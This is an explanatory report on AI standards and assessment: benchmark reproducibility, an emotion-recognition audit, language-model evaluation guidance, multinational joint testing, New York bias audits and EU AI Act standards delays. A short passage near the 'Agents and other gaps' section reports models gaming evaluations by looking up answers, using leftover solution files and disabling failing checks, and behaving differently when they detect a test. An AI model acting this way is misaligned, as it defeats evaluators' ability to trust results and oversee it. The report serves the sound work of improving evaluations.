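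Under this definition, the measurement would be reproducible for a laboratory's purposes if the hiring software's recall stayed between 0.84 and 0.86 over 20 runs, even if the software recommended a different 250 people each time. This is a better test than requiring identical outputs, because software can produce the same wrong outputs on every run.

However, a system's average results can stay stable while its decisions about individuals change. Two runs could each find 170 of the 200 suitable applicants in a sample, but not the same 170. An applicant who would get an interview on Monday but not on Tuesday has good reason to complain, even if recall is 0.85 on both days. For decisions about individuals, a standard should also require measuring how often the outcome changes for the same person. Repeated runs on the same applicants also don't reduce the uncertainty from having only 200 suitable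 people in the sample.

The proposal also does not specify how much variation is acceptable, so a profile or the provider again has to set the limit. SC 42 has begun specifications on uncertainty and on reliability in AI systems, but both were at an early stage in June 2026.

### A trial with emotion recognition

Published examples of a complete assessment are scarce. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes one that used the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a long questionnaire covering six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. An assessor uses it much as they would use a technical standard, although it isn't one in the sense used here because no recognised standards body approved it by consensus.

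The system belonged to an art installation called RIOT. A webcam records the viewer's face, a model classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the film's story changes in response. The original model was no longer under development, so the researchers rebuilt it, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again. They covered only reliability and fairness because they ran out of time for other dimensions they had also rated as medium risk.

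| | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | About 1,700 | More than 300,000 |
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The original documentation reported the model's accuracy, which was well above the 25% expected from random guessing. Testing showed that the model's confidence was barely above 25%. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options, was close to the maximum of about 1.39 for four options. The model was therefore treating all four emotions as almost equally likely, which an assessor who read only the documentation would have missed.

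The improved model passed on reliability because its accuracy exceeded a minimum of 60%, though Autischer and colleagues don't explain where that minimum came from. The model's average confidence also rose, which they treat as an improvement, but it is now about ten points higher than accuracy, so the model may well be overconfident. A calibration curve, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right, would help determine whether it is. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require one.

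Another weakness is that the two accuracy figures in the table come from different data. Before testing the improved model, the researchers added a third collection of images and removed half of the "calm" ones. TS 4213 forbids comparing models on different data. The new model is probably better, but these figures don't show by how much.

To test fairness, the researchers needed the sex, race and age of the people in the images. The datasets didn't include these, so the researchers estimated them with a software library called FairFace. Errors in those estimates affect every group result. Accuracy was 69.8% for female faces and 66.2% for male ones. It was nearly 70% for faces labelled Caucasian, 67% for Asian and 62% for African-American. The researchers considered these gaps acceptable, again without explaining the limit.

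Accuracy was only 45.6% for people aged 70 and over. The researchers couldn't find more training images of older people, and argued that this group was not the installation's main audience. They therefore recorded the problem as a known limitation and concluded that the model met the fairness criteria, but noted that the problem would have to be solved before the model was put to other uses. That may be reasonable for an art installation, but it shows how much a pass can depend on the assessor's view of the intended use.

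The assessment left four of the six dimensions untested, and the people who built the model also judged it. The results couldn't be used to certify compliance with the AI Act because, as Autischer and colleagues point out, the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and completing it is not one of the Act's conformity assessment procedures. The trial was more useful for improving the model, because the questions led the researchers to faults they then fixed.

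### Language models

A classifier gives one of a few answers, so a tester can count the mistakes. Suppose the hiring company adds a chatbot, built on a large language model, to answer applicants' questions. The chatbot can phrase a correct answer in many ways, or follow a correct answer with a false promise of an interview. The model's supplier may also update it every few weeks.

SC 42 is working on standards for such systems but had not published a dedicated test method by June 2026. ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating language-processing systems, was at the committee draft stage. Part 7 of the 42119 series will give guidance on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Part 8, which Singapore proposed, will cover systems that generate text in response to prompts. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes part 8 as the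 first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI.

The proposal for part 8, in BSI's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, describes current methods as "fragmented" and aims to make results comparable. But part 8 will not set quantities such as a minimum number of prompts, so one laboratory could follow it with 50 prompts and another with 50,000. The proposal also limits red teaming to attacks through prompts, which excludes attacks such as tampering with the training data.

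Government institutes have moved faster, though their documents are voluntary guidance rather than standards. In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. In its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes institutes from the US, the UK, Japan and the EU, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

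This guide is for independent evaluators who use existing tests. They first define what they want to measure, then check whether a benchmark measures it, partly by reading its questions. For example, a well-known test of graduate-level science is of very little use for checking whether the hiring company's chatbot gives correct information about vacancies.

Next, the testers divide the questions into three separate sets. They use two to five questions to explore how the model behaves, 70 to 80% to adjust the prompts and settings, and 20 to 30% for the reported result. They shouldn't look at the last set while making adjustments, because they might then tune the prompts to those particular questions. The International Network calls mixing up these sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and splitting the questions makes the reported result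 less precise. With 500 questions, only about 120 might remain for that result, and a score of 85% on those would be uncertain by about six points either way.

Evaluators then ask each question several times, because answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. One cause is how the provider groups requests. Evaluators also have to specify how they combine the attempts. If a model solves a task in 80% of independent attempts, it will succeed at least once in five tries 99.97% of the time, but in all five only 33% of the time. The first figure helps estimate whether a model could help an attacker who can keep trying, while the second is more relevant for a chatbot that applicants rely on.

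People can't read every answer, so a second language model often marks them using a written scoring guide. The International Network recommends checking a representative sample of the model's marks against human judgments. Evaluators should also record the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the test code. The provider matters because companies that host the same model may run it differently, for instance by storing its parameters less precisely to save money.

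These records show which version a result applies to, but not whether the result still holds after an update. Bisconti and Galisai want providers to decide in advance which changes will require a new evaluation. Without such a rule, a provider that has just released an expensive update will be tempted to call it minor.

### What does a benchmark score measure?

A score can describe how a model does on the questions in a benchmark, or how it would do on all similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces a February 2026 report, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy.

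As an extreme example, suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and a model always answers 100 of them correctly and the other 100 incorrectly. Its benchmark accuracy is 50%, and repeating the test would give the same result. But if the 200 questions are a random sample of everything applicants might ask, the generalised accuracy could easily be seven points higher or lower. To estimate it more precisely, the evaluator would need to add questions rather than repeat the same ones.

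NIST used results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to test a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty together with each language model's ability. The statistical model often gave narrower uncertainty intervals than simpler methods, but it relies on more assumptions. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in accuracy on the benchmark questions but not in generalised accuracy, which also covers similar questions outside the benchmark. A buyer who chose between two such models by rank might pay more for a difference that would disappear with other questions.

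Averages can also hide inconsistency. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, one about simple tables and one about logic, but their answers to each table question were more consistent than those to each logic question. In comments on NIST's January draft, researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" and that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate objective.

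A model may also have seen the questions during training, which makes its score too high. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched a programme that tests volunteers' models on hidden data with common scoring. This should make comparisons more trustworthy, but only for the tasks it covers. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft, released in August, that instead gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own evaluations. With this method, the hiring company would get a test that suits its chatbot, but couldn't easily compare the result with a competitor's.

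### Agents and other gaps

An agent uses tools and carries out a series of steps with little supervision. The hiring company might build one that reads applications, looks up employers online and emails candidates to arrange interviews. A tester would have to check the steps as well as the outcome, because the agent could fill every interview slot but send one candidate's details to another.

Small errors add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from mistakes will complete a task of 20 independent steps only about 67% of the time. Results also depend on the software that controls the model's tools and memory, so two laboratories testing the same model can in effect be testing different agents.

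No title on ISO's June 2026 list of SC 42 projects mentions agents. NIST's January draft partly covers them. The International Network left agents out of its July guide because they raise additional problems, including reliability and the design of the test environment. It referred evaluators to NIST and to researchers' own protocols instead. The guide also excludes red teaming, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. It does not cover how to interpret results, such as whether a score of 85% is reassuring.

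The International Network lists several unsolved problems. Evaluators have no reliable way to stop a model from refusing harmless test questions, which can make it look less capable than it is. It is also unclear whether a cheaper, smaller version of an evaluation counts as good practice, or which checks an evaluator with little money should do first. Most independent evaluators have limited budgets, and many will have to skip some checks.

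Models can also cheat. They have searched for benchmark answers online, used solution files left in the test environment and disabled checks they were failing. Evaluators can cut off internet access, isolate the test environment and search the logs for signs of cheating.

A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests that it is being tested. Sometimes its output mentions this, and the evaluator can report it. But a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and the International Network describes measuring this as an open line of research. Repeating the test would not reveal the problem, because the model could behave equally well every time and then act differently with real applicants.

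## Do standards make assessments more consistent?

Two assessors could handle these testing problems differently and reach different conclusions about the same chatbot. Supporters argue that a shared standard makes this less likely. "Consistency" can mean several things, and each depends on a different mechanism:

- Different assessors reach the same verdict on one system, because the standard gives them the same terms and the same requirements to check.
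- Buyers can compare different systems, because whoever tested them used the same method.
- Different countries accept the same evidence, because a company can put its test reports, documentation and certificates into one file and show it to every authority.

There is fairly good evidence that teams get closer test scores when they agree on the details of a test. The evidence is weaker for assessments that need judgment, and there is little sign yet that countries accept one another's evidence on AI. The most direct test of whether assessors agree would be for two certification bodies to audit the same company separately against ISO/IEC 42001. Nobody seems to have published such a study, so the evidence comes from government laboratories, a city law and older standards.

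### Three laboratories, one model

In late 2024, government AI institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore each tested the same language model, Llama 3.1 405B. The institutes belonged to the network that wrote the July 2026 guide to automated evaluation. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the tests.

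One test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore teams used the same examples. Even so, the US team measured an accuracy of 96.4%, the UK team 94.8% and the Singapore team 89.9%.

The teams then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to the way each team's code extracted the final answer from the text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, so the largest gap fell from 6.5 percentage points to 1.6.

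The other comparison used SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. Here the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The score combines precision and recall:

| Team | Prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| US | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
| UK | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |

A standard could have prevented the maths discrepancy by fixing the answer length and the rule for extracting answers. The reading scores are a harder problem, because no team had made a mistake. The US figure is closer to the best the model can do, and the UK figure is closer to what a casual user would get. A standard could require one prompt, but then the score would mostly reflect the model's performance with that prompt. The institutes also considered reporting the spread of scores across several prompts,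 which seems better, though it requires more testing.

The conditions were unusually favourable, because the experts met every week and showed one another their code, which commercial laboratories competing for clients might refuse to do. The teams also reached agreement by debugging together after the first results, so the exercise doesn't show that a written standard would have been enough.

### When assessors have to use judgment

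Whether an agent behaved safely is often debatable, unlike the answer to a maths problem, and the network ran into this difficulty when it tested agents in 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test of two models in English and eight other languages, with 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others looked harmless but contained a trap, such as a request to post a file of tweets, one of which included a password.

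Singapore ran the main tests on one platform and gave the other institutes annotation guides and automatic calculators for the results. The institutes' annotators marked each agent's actions as pass or fail, and two other language models judged the same actions. One of these models disagreed with the annotators in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41%.

The people and the model judges disagreed about whether some tasks were malicious. In one, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, which the people considered malicious and the model judges considered harmless. They also disagreed about how far an agent may go with a malicious task. When an agent began one but stopped to ask for clarification, the people failed it for having started, while some of the model judges passed it because it hadn't finished.

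Annotators also sometimes disagreed with one another over whether an action was harmful, and some gave a verdict on unclear cases that others marked "not applicable". They also had to decide whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before the test begins.

Korea's institute also varied the temperature (the randomness setting) from 0 to 1, running each value five times, and found no significant difference in the results. In this exercise, then, temperature, which a standard could easily specify, mattered less than the meaning of "harmful", which is much harder to specify. A sectoral standard could help by including worked examples of borderline cases.

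The disagreement rates compare people with language models, so they don't measure how often two professional auditors would disagree. Each main result also comes from a single run.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring and promotion software but does not set a detailed standard for doing them. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software.

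The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. If the hiring software selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment practice, treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

In an early field study, *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which applies if, for example, an employer gives the software's score more weight than any other factor. Two employers with identical software can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether they need an audit. Outsiders can't tell which employers are exempt, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

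Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits that 11 auditors had completed by November 2024. The city defines the impact ratio as a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so it cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could be the comparison group.

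In an invented example with 1,000 applicants, the group with the highest selection rate has only ten people. One auditor compares the other groups with that group. Another thinks ten people are too few to be a reliable benchmark and instead uses the large group with the highest selection rate.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Ratio, first auditor | Ratio, second auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
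| Pacific Islander | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| White | 600 | 240 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 130 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

The first auditor reports two groups with ratios below 0.80 and the second reports none, although they have the same data and software. The second auditor's worry about small numbers is reasonable, and the city's rules allow auditors to leave out ratios for groups that make up less than 2% of the data. A sentence or two in a standard could settle how auditors should handle small groups.

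Other problems would need more than a clearer formula. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and several audits had more applicants with missing data than without. A standard couldn't make applicants disclose their race. The law lets auditors use "test data" if an employer has too little data of its own. A standard could forbid auditors from producing applicants' scores with a random number generator, as some did, since those scores reveal nothing about how the software treats real people.

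Officials also disagreed about the published audits. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency that enforces the law reviewed 32 of them and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential cases. The Comptroller's December 2025 report called the enforcement "ineffective".

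The Comptroller found that the agency's staff hadn't used its existing formal workbook for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. A written method can't make assessments consistent if assessors ignore it, so someone has to check their work, which is the purpose of accreditation.

### Comparing two suppliers

In the 2024 exercise, the laboratory's choice of prompt alone moved one model's reading score by more than nine points. If two suppliers of hiring tools publish results from different laboratories and the scores differ by five points, an employer can't tell whether the higher-scoring tool is better or its laboratory worked harder on the prompts.

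New York's audits are even less useful for this purpose. An employer may publish an audit that pools data from many employers, and Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. The employers may have had different applicants and set different pass marks. If two tools with ratios of 0.85 and 0.95 ranked the same people, the first could easily have the higher ratio.

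Using the same test method and data would remove much of this inconsistency, at least for the qualities the method measures. Using the same management system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, would not, because that kind of standard doesn't measure the tools.

In the network's agent tests, the larger model's pass rate ranged from about 33% to 57% depending on the language. But different institutes marked different languages, so some of that range may be due to stricter annotators or bad translations rather than the model.

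### What older certificates achieved

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for good studies of its effects. Researchers have studied older management system standards for decades, especially ISO 9001 on quality and ISO 14001 on the environment. Their research isn't about AI, but the certificates work in much the same way.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 California companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not. The adopters were much more likely to survive. Among the survivors, sales and employment grew roughly a tenth more at the adopters. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

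In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American industrial sites and found that those certified to ISO 14001 reduced their pollution more than they would have without certification. This is closer to what a regulator would want to know than whether certified companies grow, since a company can grow after certification simply because some customers insist on a certificate.

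Both results are hard to interpret because companies choose whether to seek certification, and well-run companies are probably more likely to do so. Levine and Toffel matched companies on characteristics such as industry and size, and Potoski and Prakash used a statistical model of who joins. Neither method can fully account for factors such as a careful manager, who might have improved the company without certification.

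Other researchers have found that some certified companies change little in their daily work, which is known as symbolic adoption. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2006) surveyed ISO 9000-certified companies in China and found that they followed the standard more seriously when customers monitored them and were likely to punish failures. All these companies had passed an audit, so the audits evidently allowed very different levels of effort.

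These findings are compatible, because certified companies can do better on average even if some only keep the paperwork in order. But the average doesn't help a buyer of hiring software much, because the certificate doesn't show which kind of company the supplier is. Evidence on ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, is more limited, partly because companies rarely disclose how often attackers succeed.

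The best evidence on why auditors disagree comes from an experiment on industrial pollution in Gujarat, India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator and 473 plants. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For about half the plants, picked at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements.

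Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The limits were the same for both groups, so the difference came from the auditors' incentives. AI certifiers also depend on clients who choose and pay them. Accreditation and conflict-of-interest rules may reduce this problem, but more detailed requirements alone would not remove it.

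### Will another country accept the evidence?

World trade law gives countries a reason to use the same standards. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments must use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate goal. A regulation that has such a goal and follows an international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A code attached to the agreement applies a similar rule to standards bodies.

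Countries can enforce this rule. In 2002, Peru won a case against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for a European species even though an international food standard allowed it for others. But the exception gives governments wide discretion over AI. The EU could argue that ISO/IEC 42001 is inappropriate for protecting fundamental rights because it was not written for that purpose. The agreement covers products, so it is also unclear how far it applies to hiring software that a customer uses over the internet, which may count as a service.

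The simplest way to align standards is identical adoption, in which a national body publishes an international text unchanged under its own number. Standards Australia did this with ISO/IEC 25059, and China did it with ISO/IEC 42001, as GB/T 45081. A company that follows one version of a standard also follows the others, apart from any differences in translation.

Where the texts differ, a mapping (or "crosswalk") between their clauses can help. NIST has published mappings between its AI Risk Management Framework and several other documents, including ISO/IEC 42001. The framework calls for a fairness evaluation with documented results, for which the hiring company could reuse parts of its ISO/IEC 42001 impact assessment. But a match shows only that two clauses cover similar subjects. The company still has to check whether the impact assessment includes measured results, because a description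 of possible unfairness would not be enough.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) compares more than 40 laws and frameworks and finds both overlapping controls and country-specific requirements. Mapping the frameworks to each other saves work on the overlapping controls but can't remove the country-specific requirements.

### Why countries still diverge

The number of standards is one obstacle to consistency. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) cites a collection of more than 1,400 standards on AI and related subjects, and argues that companies don't know which ones to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance.

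Countries also want different things from AI. EN 18286 is built around EU law. China has adopted international standards on management but has written its own on the security of generative AI. Under a technical document that a Chinese standards committee published in February 2024, providers should build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of the harmless ones. The document led to a national standard in 2025.

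These requirements are more precise than most in Europe, and two Chinese laboratories could probably agree on whether a model meets them. But the content a model must refuse includes anything that violates "core socialist values", so a pass would be of limited use to a European authority concerned with discrimination or freedom of expression. China's "mandatory standards", such as one on labelling AI-generated content, are binding rules, despite being called standards.

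Some divergence is better justified. In the 2024 exercise, Llama performed better in English than in any other language tested, and much better than in Yoruba or Swahili. Kenya would therefore have good reason to ask for tests in Swahili even if it fully trusted the American laboratory that tested a model in English.

A November 2026 assessment of 24 countries suggests that they are much further ahead in writing standards than in accepting one another's evidence. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, led the assessment for the World Internet Conference, using public information up to August.

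| Activity | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Taking part in international mechanisms and sharing evaluation methods | More than half |
| Independent verification and continuing review | More than 40% |
| Mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement | Fewer than 30% |

The two-thirds figure measures activity, not quality. To count, a country generally needed national AI standards, participating membership of SC 42 and one supporting arrangement, such as a certification scheme. The researchers didn't check whether companies there used the standards. The last row combines several subjects, including investigations and rulings against foreign providers, so it is only a rough guide to whether a certificate is valid abroad. Some countries may also have arrangements the researchers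 couldn't find.

Qiao and colleagues recommend that countries begin by exchanging methods and testing systems jointly, and only gradually explore recognising one another's results. This order makes sense because a regulator is unlikely to trust a foreign laboratory before comparing its results with those of a domestic one. Recognition also needs a legal basis. Under Article 39 of the AI Act, for instance, an assessor outside the EU can do the work of a notified body only if its country has an agreement with the EU. A company with excellent evidence from a competent foreign laboratory could therefore still have to pay for a second assessment.

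### One blind spot for everyone

If a shared method is flawed, the assessments that use it can all miss the same problem. New York requires bias audits to cover race and sex but not age or disability, and nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues reviewed covered only the required groups. Audits limited to those groups could miss hiring software that treats older applicants badly. If auditors had chosen the groups themselves, some would probably have checked age.

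The 2024 maths test shows the same danger. The institutes noticed the faulty result because three teams had written their own code and got different answers. If they had all used Singapore's original settings, they would probably have agreed on about 90% and never looked for a mistake.

Defenders of standards can reply that assessors also have blind spots without them. When every auditor uses a private method, outsiders can't see what each method leaves out, and persuading one auditor to test for age doesn't change what the others test. Anyone who reads a shared method can notice that age is missing, and one correction reaches every auditor who follows it.

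That reply is convincing for gaps that a reader can spot, such as a missing group, but less so for errors in code or data, which come to light mainly when somebody does the work differently. A standard can allow for this by requiring a common set of tests, reported in the same way, and leaving part of the testing time for checks that the assessor chooses. For important systems, it could also require a second team to repeat a sample of the common tests with its own code. This would make assessments more expensive, but when the two teams disagreed, as they sometimes would, somebody would have a reason to find out why.

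## Can standards change faster than law?

When two teams find out why a shared method misled them, somebody has to correct the standard. Supporters argue that this is much faster than correcting a law. A committee of experts can rewrite a clause without waiting for a parliament, and its members usually understand the subject better than legislators do. The law can stay as it is because it specifies only the required result. Article 12 of the AI Act, for example, requires logs that help to reveal new risks, and that duty would still make sense if a different technology replaced today's AI systems.

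The AI Act is a good test of this argument because the law and its standards are both recent and most of the dates are public. So far, the evidence is against it. The first standard took slightly longer to gain legal effect than the Act took to pass, and the EU had to amend the Act partly because the standards were late.

### From request to citation

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. According to a timeline from the European Parliament's research service, the two bodies missed that deadline and the August 2025 deadline set in the amended request of June 2025. The second deadline was hardly realistic, because the Commission had found basic faults in the drafts only four months before setting it.

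| Date | Standards | Law |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| May 2023 | Commission requests standards by April 2025 | |
| July 2024 | | AI Act appears in the Official Journal |
| June 2025 | Commission amends its request, with a deadline of August 2025 | |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures | |
| November 2025 | | Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
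| January 2026 | Enquiry on EN 18286 closes without enough support | |
| June 2026 | EN 18286 passes its Formal Vote | Parliament and Council approve the postponement |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 | Postponement enters into force |
| October 2026 | Commission cites EN 18286 | |
| December 2027 | | Duties begin for listed uses, such as hiring |
| August 2028 | | Duties begin for AI inside regulated products |

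Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, dates the approval of the EN 18286 project to October 2024. A year later, the working group's experts unanimously agreed on a text, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The national members then rejected it. The confederation's February 2026 newsletter reports that the text had too little support, both by number of members and when votes were weighted by population, and that it drew 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed an answer to each comment, and the group set aside five days in London in March for the answers still in dispute.

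Some of the countries that voted no probably just wanted changes, since the revised text passed in June. But the episode shows that expert committees can be slow because even a text that everyone in the room supports may still need the consent of people who were not there.

EN 18286 took two years from October 2024, which is quick for a document that more than 30 countries vote on, but three years and five months from the Commission's request. The AI Act took three years and three months from proposal to publication, and legislators used some of that time to add a chapter on general-purpose models.

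CEN and CENELEC were only partly to blame for the delay. The drafters spent more than a year writing standards for a law that was still changing, and the request that matched the final Act arrived two months after the original deadline. EN 18286 was probably one of the easier standards to write because the drafters could adapt clauses from ISO/IEC 42001, whereas no similar text existed for the fairness of hiring software under EU law.

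### The emergency measures of October 2025

On 30 September 2025, the technical board that oversees the work of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new AI projects with no direct link to the Commission's request. The pause was to last until the requested standards had gone through public enquiry and the working groups had dealt with the comments. The board accepted that some of the blocked proposals met market demand, so faster work on the AI Act depended partly on delaying other AI standards.

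Two weeks later, the board adopted a stronger package to make the key standards available by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls the package exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If a draft passed its enquiry vote, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a Formal Vote.

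Skipping the Formal Vote saves much more time than the few weeks of voting, because the committee would publish the standard first and deal with comments from the enquiry in the next edition. A company could therefore follow a standard with faults the committee already knew about.

Some experts in the working groups raised concerns about the board's decisions, and JTC 21's chair drew up an implementation plan to take account of them. Their concerns are understandable, since someone who had spent two years on a draft might find that a handful of colleagues had rewritten it and that only "final comments" were still welcome. CEN and CENELEC correctly replied that the enquiry remained open to everyone, but a comment at that stage has less influence if the committee can leave it for the next edition. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that JTC 21 also adopted a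 new calendar in November, with strict time limits for resolving comments.

The measures had saved little time by the summer of 2026. EN 18286 failed its enquiry vote, so it couldn't skip the Formal Vote. The draft on computer vision had finished its enquiry by July and was also heading for another vote. By then, several of the other standards could no longer meet the target of the end of 2026.

### Where the other standards are

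Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed the stage of most drafts on 10 July. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, covers some of the remaining drafts.

| Subject | Draft | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry until 30 July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public enquiry until 30 July 2026 |
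| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public enquiry until 20 August 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission in July; enquiry due in September |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | With the Commission in July; enquiry due in September |
| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | Enquiry finished by July; another vote to follow |
| Transparency; human oversight | prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | In development in July |
| Accuracy and robustness | Previously prEN 18229-2 | Working group's text due to go to the Commission early in 2026 |
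| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development in July |

The European Parliament's timeline, last updated on 21 October, still lists everything except EN 18286 as under development. If the enquiries on bias and datasets opened in September and lasted the usual 12 weeks, they will have ended around the start of December.

The entry on accuracy and robustness is the most confusing. In February, one draft covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and a second covered accuracy and robustness. By July, JTC 21 had split the first draft into three, and the transparency draft had the number previously used for accuracy and robustness. The Luxembourg list has no part on accuracy and robustness. The work may just have a new number, but a company that wants to know how the EU expects it to measure accuracy has good reason to worry.

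The logging draft, *prEN 18229-1*, was due to go to public enquiry in February 2025 but did not go until May 2026, according to its iTeh Standards page. JTC 21 began a technical report to help companies prepare while they waited for the standards, but in July 2026 that report was also a draft.

EN 18286 took almost nine months to go from the end of its enquiry to its citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the standards on risk management and cybersecurity in late April 2027, and the one on logging in mid-May. The standards on bias and datasets would follow in August or September, about three months before the duties on hiring software begin. These dates are only rough projections, because a draft could move faster if it passes its enquiry vote, or take much longer if it fails the Commission's assessment.

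Three months is very little time for a company to change how it collects data, retrain its model and test it again. Companies were already struggling with this problem in early 2025, when they expected the duties to begin in August 2026. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, about the difficulties of applying the standards. They focused particularly on startups and other small companies, and describe harmonised standards as the "cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". A sample of 23 leading organisations can't show what a typical company will spend, and companies have an interest in later deadlines, but retraining and retesting a model takes time whatever companies estimate.

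Suppose the maker of the hiring software designs its own logs in 2026. If a standard in 2027 requires different records, the company can pay to rebuild the logs, or keep them and defend them in its technical documentation. If it waits for the standard, it may not be ready in time. A large company can afford to start early and correct its work later, but a startup with five engineers may have to choose between the risk of starting early and the risk of waiting.

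### The law changed first

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act. EU governments' representatives confirmed a compromise with Parliament on 13 May 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June (EUR-Lex, footnote in the published law). The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun.

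The whole process took just over eight months. The preamble, also on EUR-Lex, names the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason for the amendment, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. The amendment gave providers of listed systems, such as hiring software, another 16 months, and makers of products containing high-risk AI another 12.

The Commission originally proposed to tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards. That would have spared companies from complying without any standards, but it would also have let delays in private committees postpone the law's protections. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the duties on hiring software will begin in December 2027 even if the standard on bias isn't ready.

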